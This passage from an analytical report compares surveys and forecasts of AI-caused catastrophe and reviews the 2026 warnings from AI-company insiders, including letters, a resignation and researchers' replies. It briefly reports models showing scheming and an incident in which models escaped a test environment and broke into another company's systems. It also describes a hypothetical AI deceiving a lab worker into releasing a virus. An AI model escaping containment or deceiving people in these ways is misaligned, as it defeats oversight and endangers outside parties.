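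But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One very severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. They also warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts.

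The Forecasting Research Institute used an even lower threshold. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its panel for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

| Survey | Date | What counted as the disaster | Period | Answer |
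|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, general extinction question | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, highest-rated risk | Late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | Five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | Median 62% |

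The figures in the last column rise steeply over eighteen months mostly because the later polls happened to use less severe definitions of catastrophe. The last two rows are fairly consistent with each other, since a 21.5% chance over five years would come to about 70% over twenty-five years if it stayed the same in every five-year period. Both groups of respondents may largely have had in mind an expensive disaster that humanity would survive, such as a huge cyberattack.

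The institute's panel has an advantage over every other poll in this section because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In the first wave, and again in the eighth in spring 2026, panel members chose how important AI would turn out to be. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most common choice among superforecasters was "technology of the decade" (38%) in the first wave and "technology of the century" (43%) in the eighth. The experts' answers changed less.

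This is rare evidence of people revising their views. But the people who changed their views most were skilled forecasters, few of whom are likely to be machine learning researchers. They were also judging how much AI would matter, and someone could upgrade it to the technology of the century because she expected it to cure diseases rather than cause a catastrophe.

### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

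The most recent poll has the most striking results but the weakest method. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers not yet peer-reviewed, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech.

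On the most advanced systems, 39.2% of respondents wanted developers to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. On a separate question, 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

In the Cybernews poll, 55% chose either slower or halted progress, compared with the 34% who preferred slower progress in ESPAI's 2024 survey. With about 100 answers, the Cybernews figure has a sampling error of about ten points either way, too little to explain the 21-point gap. A real change of opinion is one possible explanation. Playtech notes that warnings from current and former employees of AI companies had made the debate about existential risk more visible by the time of the poll.

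The questions and the respondents also differ. ESPAI asks which pace would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen to the development of frontier systems and offered a halt as an option. Playtech gives no response rate and does not explain how Cybernews found its 103 respondents. If Cybernews sent thousands of invitations, the few who replied could easily be those with the strongest feelings. There is no earlier Cybernews poll to compare with this one, and the article says the results do not represent a consensus among scientists.

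Comparing other answers could suggest a misleading trend. In the Cybernews survey, 20.4% of respondents called misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, the greatest risk of the next ten years. In the 2024 London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 4.0% named alignment and control as their main worry. Most of that gap probably reflects the form of the question, since Cybernews reported its answers under a few broad headings, while O'Donovan and colleagues sorted free-text answers into 51. Even under Cybernews's broad headings, misuse by people came first with 37.9%, followed by effects on society such as the concentration of power with 28.2%.

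In the Cybernews poll, 9.7% of respondents expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. This isn't comparable to the 9% mean on ESPAI's value question in 2023, which is the average probability respondents gave that outcome. If every researcher put the chance at 9%, ESPAI's mean would be 9%, but the share expecting that outcome would be zero.

A month after the poll, Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that unease about the pace of AI was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", citing a survey, apparently this one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even if the 55% is accurate, it is doubtful that the unease had only recently spread beyond that group, because about a third of ESPAI's respondents already preferred slower progress in October 2023, in a sample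 27 times as large as the poll's.

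## Public warnings by researchers in 2025 and 2026

A Bloomberg article of September 2026, which the Greek site Insider.gr relayed, recalled that for most of the previous two years the "doomers" who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument. AI Impacts ran its survey during this period, in December 2024. AI models had shown some worrying habits, such as scheming, but most of the attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. The warnings continued, and in 2025 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

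Bloomberg was describing public debate, and researchers' anonymous answers did not change in the same way. In the December 2024 survey, which fell within those two years, researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction were slightly higher than in 2023.

The article put the turning point in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, and many of the researchers who spoke out over the next few months cited this incident or similar ones at other developers.

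### The July letter from company employees

Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

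One copy of the statement lists 1,171 signers, and later counts are slightly higher. The signers worked at OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Thinking Machines and Anthropic, among others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*. Many were ordinary technical staff, but the list also includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with four of his co-founders. Two non-profit organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

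Hinton left Google in 2023 before he spoke freely. The employees who signed in 2026 took less risk, at least at two of the companies. Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing AI development, and that Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that same week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Some people who had been worried for years may have signed in July because their bosses had made it safe.

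The wording also made signing easy. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised the organisers for leaving out the full extent of the danger, so that people could sign without accepting any particular view of the risk. He also took the signatures as proof that many employees are "terrified" of what might come next, but signatures cannot show fear if people could sign without being afraid. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement named extinction, so signing it is stronger evidence of fear of catastrophe than signing the July letter.

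The copy with 1,171 names includes 76 personal comments from signers. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the competition between companies a "deadly race" and wrote that people must slow it down "to survive". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, wanted American leadership for the sake of "the liberties of the free world".

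Several signers also said that AI progress had surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google measuring what AI systems can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also of Google, had worked in AI for a decade and wrote that progress kept exceeding her predictions, however often she revised them. People in these jobs are well placed to notice a change in the technology. But about 6% of the signers commented, and the website's editors chose which comments to display first, so nobody can tell how many of the others signed for the same reason.

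### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computationally intensive phase of building a language model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

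Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives and senior researchers who choose moderate words for the press had told him in private that they were afraid. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but felt compelled to race because someone less careful might otherwise get there first.

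If he is right, concern inside the companies is much greater than their public statements suggest, just as anonymous survey answers in 2022 showed more concern than researchers had voiced in public. But he was reporting private conversations and did not say how many people had told him this. Colleagues who share their fears with a worried person are also probably more worried than average. AI Impacts cannot easily check the claim, because its surveys probably reach too few researchers at the leading companies.

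Coxon wanted the companies to agree on a slower pace, and he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also urged the companies' researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions.

### Replies from Hubinger and Christiano

Some of Coxon's colleagues answered within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but said the company was "trying its best" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

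Hubinger's figure is easy to confuse with the median of 10% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, but is far more pessimistic because it covers only ten years and only literal extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute provides a better comparison. In late spring 2026, it asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population.

| Who | Disaster | By when | Chance |
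|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | At least 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Same | Same | 2050 | 2% |
| Same | Same | 2100 | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | Everyone dies | About 2036 | More than 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the experts' figure for 2050, although he was judging a worse disaster over a shorter period. The institute's superforecasters gave an even lower median estimate of 0.88% by 2050. The panel answered before the July incidents, so some of the gap could reflect later news. When the institute asked its forecasters to assume rapid progress in AI, their estimates roughly doubled, which would still leave them far below Hubinger's.

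The next day Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, who had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others. Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had worked on the subject for at least ten years, so his concern was not new, but he seems to have changed his view of how soon this could happen.

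Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts within two days of Coxon's first post and credited him with prompting people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak. Some of them, like Hubinger, had chosen careers in safety research, which tends to attract people who are already worried. Coxon's warning is in one respect stronger evidence of a change in researchers' views, because his job was to make models more capable, but his resignation is weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe.

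### Palisade's interviews

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, then published a series of video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By the time SmartMania described the series, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, a figure he called absurdly high. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

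Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced these risks. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also states that it broadly agrees with Coxon, and a researcher who thought him foolish might not have wanted to take part. The interviews help show how worried insiders reason and why they stay in their jobs, but not how common such views are among the thousands of people who work at these companies.

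### Who spoke first in 2026

In the run of statements that began in July, people inside the companies spoke before university professors did.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | More than 1,100 company employees, from technical staff to a chief executive | The world needs tools for pacing AI development |
| 8 September | Coxon, a researcher in his twenties | The companies are gambling with people's lives |
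| 9–10 September | Hubinger and Christiano, established safety researchers | Coxon is right, and the danger may be near |
| 12 September | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | AI development should slow down |
| By 19 September | More than 100 AI experts | AI companies need independent oversight |
| 13 October | About 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio | An international body should oversee AI containment |

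In 2023 the order was closer to the reverse, because Bengio and Hinton had both spoken out before the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement.

Hinton and Bengio had been warning the public for three years before the July letter, so eminent researchers were not late to join a revolt by junior staff. The letter's organisers were collecting the names of company employees, which excluded professors without company jobs. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and one of the most prominent signers, signed as a vice president at Meta. Company leaders had also spoken publicly before the letter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently called for an international standards body for new AI models, an idea Altman had endorsed, and Chan mentioned Hassabis in her comment on the letter.

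Coxon is the clearest case of a younger researcher whose warning drew replies from better-known people. Before he left, safety-minded researchers had resigned from OpenAI with similar complaints.

The two scientists' letters were narrower than the warnings that came before them. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, describes the September letter as a call for more independent oversight of the most advanced companies. The signers of the October letter, who came from 34 countries, were concerned with AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They wanted developers to keep such models off outside networks at first and wanted a register of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A computer security expert who did not fear extinction could have signed that letter. Bengio went further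 in a WIRED interview, reported in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, and said that companies need to slow down so that society can prepare.

Irving told Reuters that Amodei's call for a slower pace did not go far enough. He argued that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's agreement, and that any of them could stop without it.

### Researchers who rejected the warnings

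Yann LeCun, who did not sign the October letter, argued that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Coxon had called the same events "warning shots". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can build an insecure test environment and also have models that are alarmingly good at finding its flaws. LeCun's explanation would gain support if better-built environments contained the next generation of models.

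Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to claims like those of Hubinger and others. She said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that those that aren't resemble religious arguments. She has a point about the numbers. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not disprove Hubinger's "more than 10%", since he thought survival possible and perhaps likely. It would not disprove an estimate of 0.1% either, so her objection is a reason to distrust every number in this debate, including the low ones. Some of the steps towards disaster are easier to test, such as whether models deceive their makers or break out of confinement.

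Khlaaf told WIRED that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. She objected that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. A survey with questions only about extinction would probably have counted her as unconcerned.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, questioned a common scenario in which AI kills everyone by designing a plague. He compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, except that the steps must also happen at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. If it were simple, he said, designing drugs would be simple too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, replied in the same article that a much cleverer AI could trick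 a person in a laboratory into building and releasing the virus. Larsen explained how an AI might get someone to do the physical work, but he didn't answer Xing's point that the work usually fails. The strength of that point depends on how much better than human biologists a future system would be, which neither Xing nor Larsen can measure yet.

Outside the field, the Pentagon also rejected Coxon's warning, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

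### No comparable survey since December 2024

Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of machine learning researchers AI Impacts' questions since December 2024. The Cybernews poll of October came after most of these events. Nearly half of its respondents expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very good or fairly good, according to Playtech, but a single small poll can't show a trend. There is therefore no good measure of whether the wider field became more worried in 2026.

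The letters of July and October 2026 don't show whether more researchers became worried after 2023, even though they carry far more names from inside the industry than anyone had collected before. If the people who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey were typical, about 9,000 of the 20,066 authors it wrote to already saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. The two letters together collected about 1,600 names. All of those signers could have been worried since 2023, and it is just as possible that thousands of other researchers changed their minds in 2026 and signed nothing.

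A new survey would help, but its results might be slow to appear. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the results it collected in December 2024, and at that speed the results of a December 2026 survey would come out in September 2028.

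## Whether the answers can be compared from one survey to the next

The claim that researchers became more worried after 2023 rests largely on a small difference between the ESPAI waves of October 2023 and December 2024. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance rose from about 46.5% to 51%. A modest change in who replied, or in how they understood the question, could produce a difference of that size or hide a larger one.

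Most critics of ESPAI have a different complaint, that it overstates researchers' fear, and AI Impacts has mostly answered it. But if worried people are always more willing to reply, every wave overstates concern by about the same amount. Only an error that changes between waves can distort the trend.

### Fewer people replied

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached replied in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. If 51% of those who replied in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, they made up about 5% of everyone invited. The 90% who didn't reply could all agree with them or all disagree, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The same arithmetic gives 7% to 92% for 2023. The extremes are implausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

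In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 results, one commenter raised non-response bias, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how large it might be. Nobody has measured it, but one can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the 2024 result.

Portfolio reports 1,489 answers with a median of 10%. About 759 people, or 51%, answered 10% or more. Suppose 30 of them, 2% of the sample, replied only because they were worried. Without them, 729 of the remaining 1,459 answers would be 10% or more, which is just under half, so the median would fall below 10%, most likely to 5%. Because 51% is a rounded figure, the number of such respondents needed to raise the median to 10% could be as low as 16 or as high as 44.

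About 125 extra worried respondents, or 8% of the sample, would be enough to explain the whole rise in the share from 46.5% to 51%. That is still not a large bias. If nobody changed their mind between the surveys, and worried and unworried researchers both replied at a rate of 15% in 2023, then reply rates of 11% among the worried and 9.1% among the others in 2024 would produce the 51% that AI Impacts found.

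Bias in who replied is much less likely to explain the level of concern. If only a quarter of the field saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, worried researchers would have had to reply at about three times the rate of the rest to make up 51% of the sample.

### How AI Impacts defends its sample

AI Impacts' main defence against the charge of selection bias is that people do not know what the survey covers when they decide whether to reply. The invitation is vague and everyone gets the same payment, so a researcher who never thinks about extinction has the same reason to reply as one who fears it. In 2022 Katja Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, sometimes including an institute known for its work on AI risk. According to AI Impacts, every combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

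The defence was probably weaker by December 2024, because newspapers had reported the previous results that January. Scientific American describes their headlines as all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The publicity could have drawn in worried researchers or put off sceptics like Thomas Dietterich, who had already declined to take part in 2023. Grace argues that expanding from two venues to six in 2023 reduced the share of invited people who might already know the survey, but that argument does not carry over to 2024, when AI Impacts used the same six venues.

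There is a little evidence that some sceptics chose not to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and 12 did. One objected that such surveys would lead to pressure to slow AI down, and another that they would lead to neglect of "systemic problems". Thousands of people didn't reply, so 12 explanations are too few to show how common such objections were.

AI Impacts also points out that few people leave once they see the questions. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 left without answering anything. Those 492 could have seen at most three pages before having to give an answer, and extinction first came up on the third. Of the 2,778 who answered something, 95% finished. Grace considers the worst case, in which the least worried 5% dropped out and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at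 the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

The 2024 median does not pass this test. Of the 1,580 respondents AI Impacts analysed, 1,489 answered the extinction question. If the other 91 had all answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would be 48%, and the median would fall below 10%. It would be enough for 61 of them to have answered that way. The test is deliberately harsh, but it means that AI Impacts can defend the 2023 median of 5% much more firmly than the 2024 median of 10%. The 2022 survey is weaker still on this point, because only 73% of its respondents finished.

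Grace's strongest evidence that interest in AI's social impacts didn't skew the sample comes from respondents who had thought little about them. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which makes it unlikely that activists filled the sample. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", the median answer to the extinction question was 5%, the same as for everyone. People who had thought so little about the topic are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because of it.

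This evidence supports the 2023 level well, but it is weaker support for the change since then. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the extinction question, so a sample with more of them would produce higher answers. How much higher is unclear, because the figures Grace and colleagues give for the value question are inconsistent. In one table, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them exceeded 10%. The 71% is probably the mistake, because only 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%, and both figures could be right only if almost none of the roughly 970 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount did so. If the 71% were correct, the proportion of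 people who had thought a lot would need to rise by only about 12 points to raise the share of high answers by 4.5 points.

### Known differences between those who reply and those who don't

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her 2023 survey invitation because she does not usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior and get fewer emails, or are keen to have their voices heard.

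She was right about seniority. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, and found that several groups had responded less often than others.

| Group | How often they took part, relative to others | How their answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Median of 5% on the extinction question, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% | Fewer extreme expectations, good or bad |
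| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
| People who studied in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% on the extinction question, against 5% for Europe and North America |

Citation counts had little effect on concern, so the shortage of senior respondents does not seem to have distorted the results much. The shortage of respondents who studied in Asia would have made the field look slightly less worried than it is.

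In the example above, in which nobody changed their mind, unworried researchers replied 83% as often as worried ones. That is close to the smallest gap in the table, so a bias big enough to produce the 2024 rise by itself would be quite ordinary. However, the gap in reply rates would have had to emerge between the two surveys and closely match differences in opinion. AI Impacts has not shown whether this happened.

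Grace concedes that AI Impacts could do more to measure the bias, for example by offering some people much more than $50. The commenter in the discussion of the 2023 survey had proposed something similar, inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each of them $100. The commenter estimated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on paying respondents, so the smaller survey would cost less only if fewer than about 35% replied. A 35% response rate would still produce nearly 1,400 answers, with a sampling error under three points, and 65% of the sample would not have replied, compared with 90% in the 2024 survey.

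### The comparison with the London survey

AI Impacts also defends its method by comparing it with the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. Grace concedes that this survey is 53% larger than ESPAI, but gives its response rate as 4%, against ESPAI's 15%. She also says that O'Donovan and colleagues do not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, did not choose whom to survey in a transparent way, and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires.

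The response rates are not quite comparable, because ESPAI's 15% includes people who did not finish and the London survey's 4% does not. ESPAI's rate is still higher on either measure, at 15% against 7.6% counting everyone who started, and 14% against about 4% counting only those who finished. Grace's complaint about transparency is less convincing, since the London team say they emailed a random selection of authors from a public archive of papers.

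Grace wrote this before AI Impacts published its 2024 results. The 2024 survey had a lower response rate, and AI Impacts removed 23% of the replies because it had invited those people by mistake. ESPAI's method still looks better, mainly because of the payment and the vague invitation, but its advantage over the London survey was smaller in 2024 than in 2023.

### A different group each year

The field changes between waves, so the answers could shift even if everyone replied. The 2023 survey expanded from two venues to six, which could have contributed to the fall from 48% to 38% in the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 48%, the share among authors who published only at the four added venues would have had to be about 24% to bring the overall figure down to 38%.

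Grace and colleagues say that opinions in the two groups were similar, but their published table compares only forecast dates, not answers about extinction. Authors from the original two venues and authors from the added ones differed by about three months on the date for HLMI and about six years on the date for automating all occupations. The close match between NeurIPS and ICML authors and the full sample is weaker evidence than it looks, because those authors made up 58% of that sample. If they differed from everyone else by ten points, they would differ from the full sample by only about four. The match still makes it unlikely that the new venues caused the fall in 2023, though a table of risk answers by venue would be better evidence. AI Impacts kept the same six venues in 2024, so the expansion cannot explain the rise that year.

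A larger share of newcomers in the 2024 survey could have raised the level of concern, because newer researchers are slightly more worried than experienced ones. In 2023, 54.4% of people with at least five years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% of all respondents. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the figure for people with less experience must have been about 61%. If newcomers had grown from 50% to 60% of the sample, the overall figure would have risen by about 0.7 points, much less than the 4.5-point rise on the extinction question. The two questions and their thresholds differ, but the seniority gap looks far too small to explain the rise. People who entered the field because of ChatGPT may differ more from their seniors than earlier newcomers did, but nobody has tested that.

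A change in where respondents had studied could have had a larger effect. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 had studied in Asia. The published results do not include the share in each region who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, but 55% for Asia and 41% for everyone else would fit the known medians and the overall 46.5%. With those figures, the share of respondents who had studied in Asia would have had to rise from 39% to about 71% to produce the 51% found in 2024. A change that large in one year is hard to believe, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

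Other changes in the field could hide a real increase. The leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so AI Impacts misses more of their staff. In 2023 researchers in industry gave the same median answer as academics, but most people in industry do not work at the leading companies, where some insiders say that fear is common. Suppose staff at those companies had made up 5% of the 2023 sample, and 70% of them had given at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the 2024 sample had included none of them, the share of all respondents giving at least 10% would have fallen by a little more than one point, even if nobody had changed their mind.

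A researcher who becomes alarmed enough to leave the field also drops off next year's list of people to survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like ESPAI may contain too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. Mitchell similarly complained that AI Impacts leaves out AI ethics conferences such as FAccT and AIES. It has left them out of every wave, so the omission affects whose concern is measured more than it affects the measured change in concern.

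### The same words in a different year

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means.

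Van Erven is right that the question is vague, but a more precise question might not get lower answers. In 2023, the version that named loss of control as the cause had a higher median answer than the general one.

AI Impacts used the same wording in both years, so its vagueness can create a false trend only if people began to read it differently. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean rule by machines or a few companies holding all the power. If discussion in 2024 led people to think of more such outcomes, answers would have risen even if nobody had become more afraid of extinction. The opposite could have happened in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's statement had recently made extinction the main subject of debate. There is no direct evidence for either effect.

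The order of the questions may also matter. In 2023 AI Impacts added questions about a wider range of risks, and half the respondents answered questions on everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Someone who had just thought about deepfakes might have put more of their 100 points on a bad outcome and fewer on an extremely bad one. That could explain some of the fall in the value question's mean from 14% to 9%, and so could hide a rise in concern. AI Impacts assigned people to the two halves at random and has released its data, so anyone could test this by comparing them.

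Small changes in wording do not always affect answers. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a version of the safety research question with an extra example, about bias in AI, and detected no difference in their answers.

Probability estimates depend more on how the question is asked. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". ESPAI asks for a percentage and gives no examples. Perhaps many people who write 5% mean only "very unlikely" and would write 0.01% if prompted to think about small numbers.

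Grace doubts that respondents who wrote 5% meant a tiny number. She argues that a person who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of those were attempts at tiny numbers too. She adds that people have seen the effect only once, and that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. Her argument about whole numbers is good, but it applies less well to someone who means 1% or 2% and writes 5% because it sounds like a small chance.

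The habit of writing 5% to mean "unlikely" would be more likely to hide a rise than to create one. A researcher whose real estimate went from 0.5% to 3% might write 5% both times, and the survey would not show the sixfold increase. The habit would create a false rise only if researchers started writing 10% instead of 5% to mean "unlikely".

Dietterich also objected that some of ESPAI's questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, since respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. But accuracy matters less for a trend than for a forecast. Someone who estimates the chance of extinction badly can still truthfully report being more worried than last year, provided they turn worry into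 a number the same way both times.

Some critics distrust AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, because it has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money pays respondents in order to reduce bias. Any influence the funders have had could affect the trend only if it had grown between the surveys, and AI Impacts changed its questions very little.

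### What a panel would show

Because ESPAI draws a new sample each time, two very different histories could produce the same figures. The table shows how the share of 100 hypothetical researchers giving at least a 10% chance could rise from 46.5% to 51%.

| Answers in the two surveys | Few people change | Many people change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% both times | 49 | 29 |
| Rose to 10% or more | 4.5 | 24.5 |
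| Fell below 10% | 0 | 20 |
| 10% or more both times | 46.5 | 26.5 |

A few researchers may have become worried while everyone else's views stayed stable, or nearly half of the field may have switched sides within 14 months. The second possibility would suggest that many people make up a number on the spot. A warning from a famous colleague could plausibly explain the first, but the second would hardly need such an explanation. Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could distinguish these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey reached 84 of the 2016 respondents, too few to do this well.

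A panel also measures change more precisely, because each person's answering habits affect both of their answers and largely cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people answer twice, and 8% of them move up across the 10% line while 3.5% move down. The uncertainty in the net rise of 4.5 points would be about 1.1 points. With two separate samples of 1,000, it would be about 2.2 points, and the same rise would be hard to distinguish from chance.

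People would still drop out of a survey that questioned the same group each time, but its organizers would have their earlier answers. They could check whether the dropouts had been less worried than those who stayed, and correct for any difference. AI Impacts knows the citation counts and workplaces of some of the people who did not respond to its invitations, but not what they think about extinction.

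The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes them as highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Monthly surveys can show whether opinions changed before or after a particular event, which surveys 14 months apart cannot. But the panel started too late to record what its members thought in 2023, and only some of them are machine learning researchers.

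A panel doesn't solve problems of wording either. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of members would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute first reported as though it were the probability of the scenario. The two can differ widely, because a member could predict 23% while being certain that the rest of the panel would choose something else. The institute corrected the wording in its report after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to its *Introducing LEAP*.

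AI Impacts might be able to build a small panel from surveys it has already run, because many researchers publish at these venues every year and some probably answered in both 2023 and 2024. If half of the 2,778 respondents from 2023 qualified again and a fifth of those replied, the panel would have about 280 people. With the same rates of change as in the example above, the uncertainty would be about two points, which would give a rough answer on whether individuals had become more worried. But AI Impacts could only do this if it had kept a confidential record of who gave which answers, and it promised respondents that it would anonymise the results.

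## Senior endorsement or more capable AI as the cause

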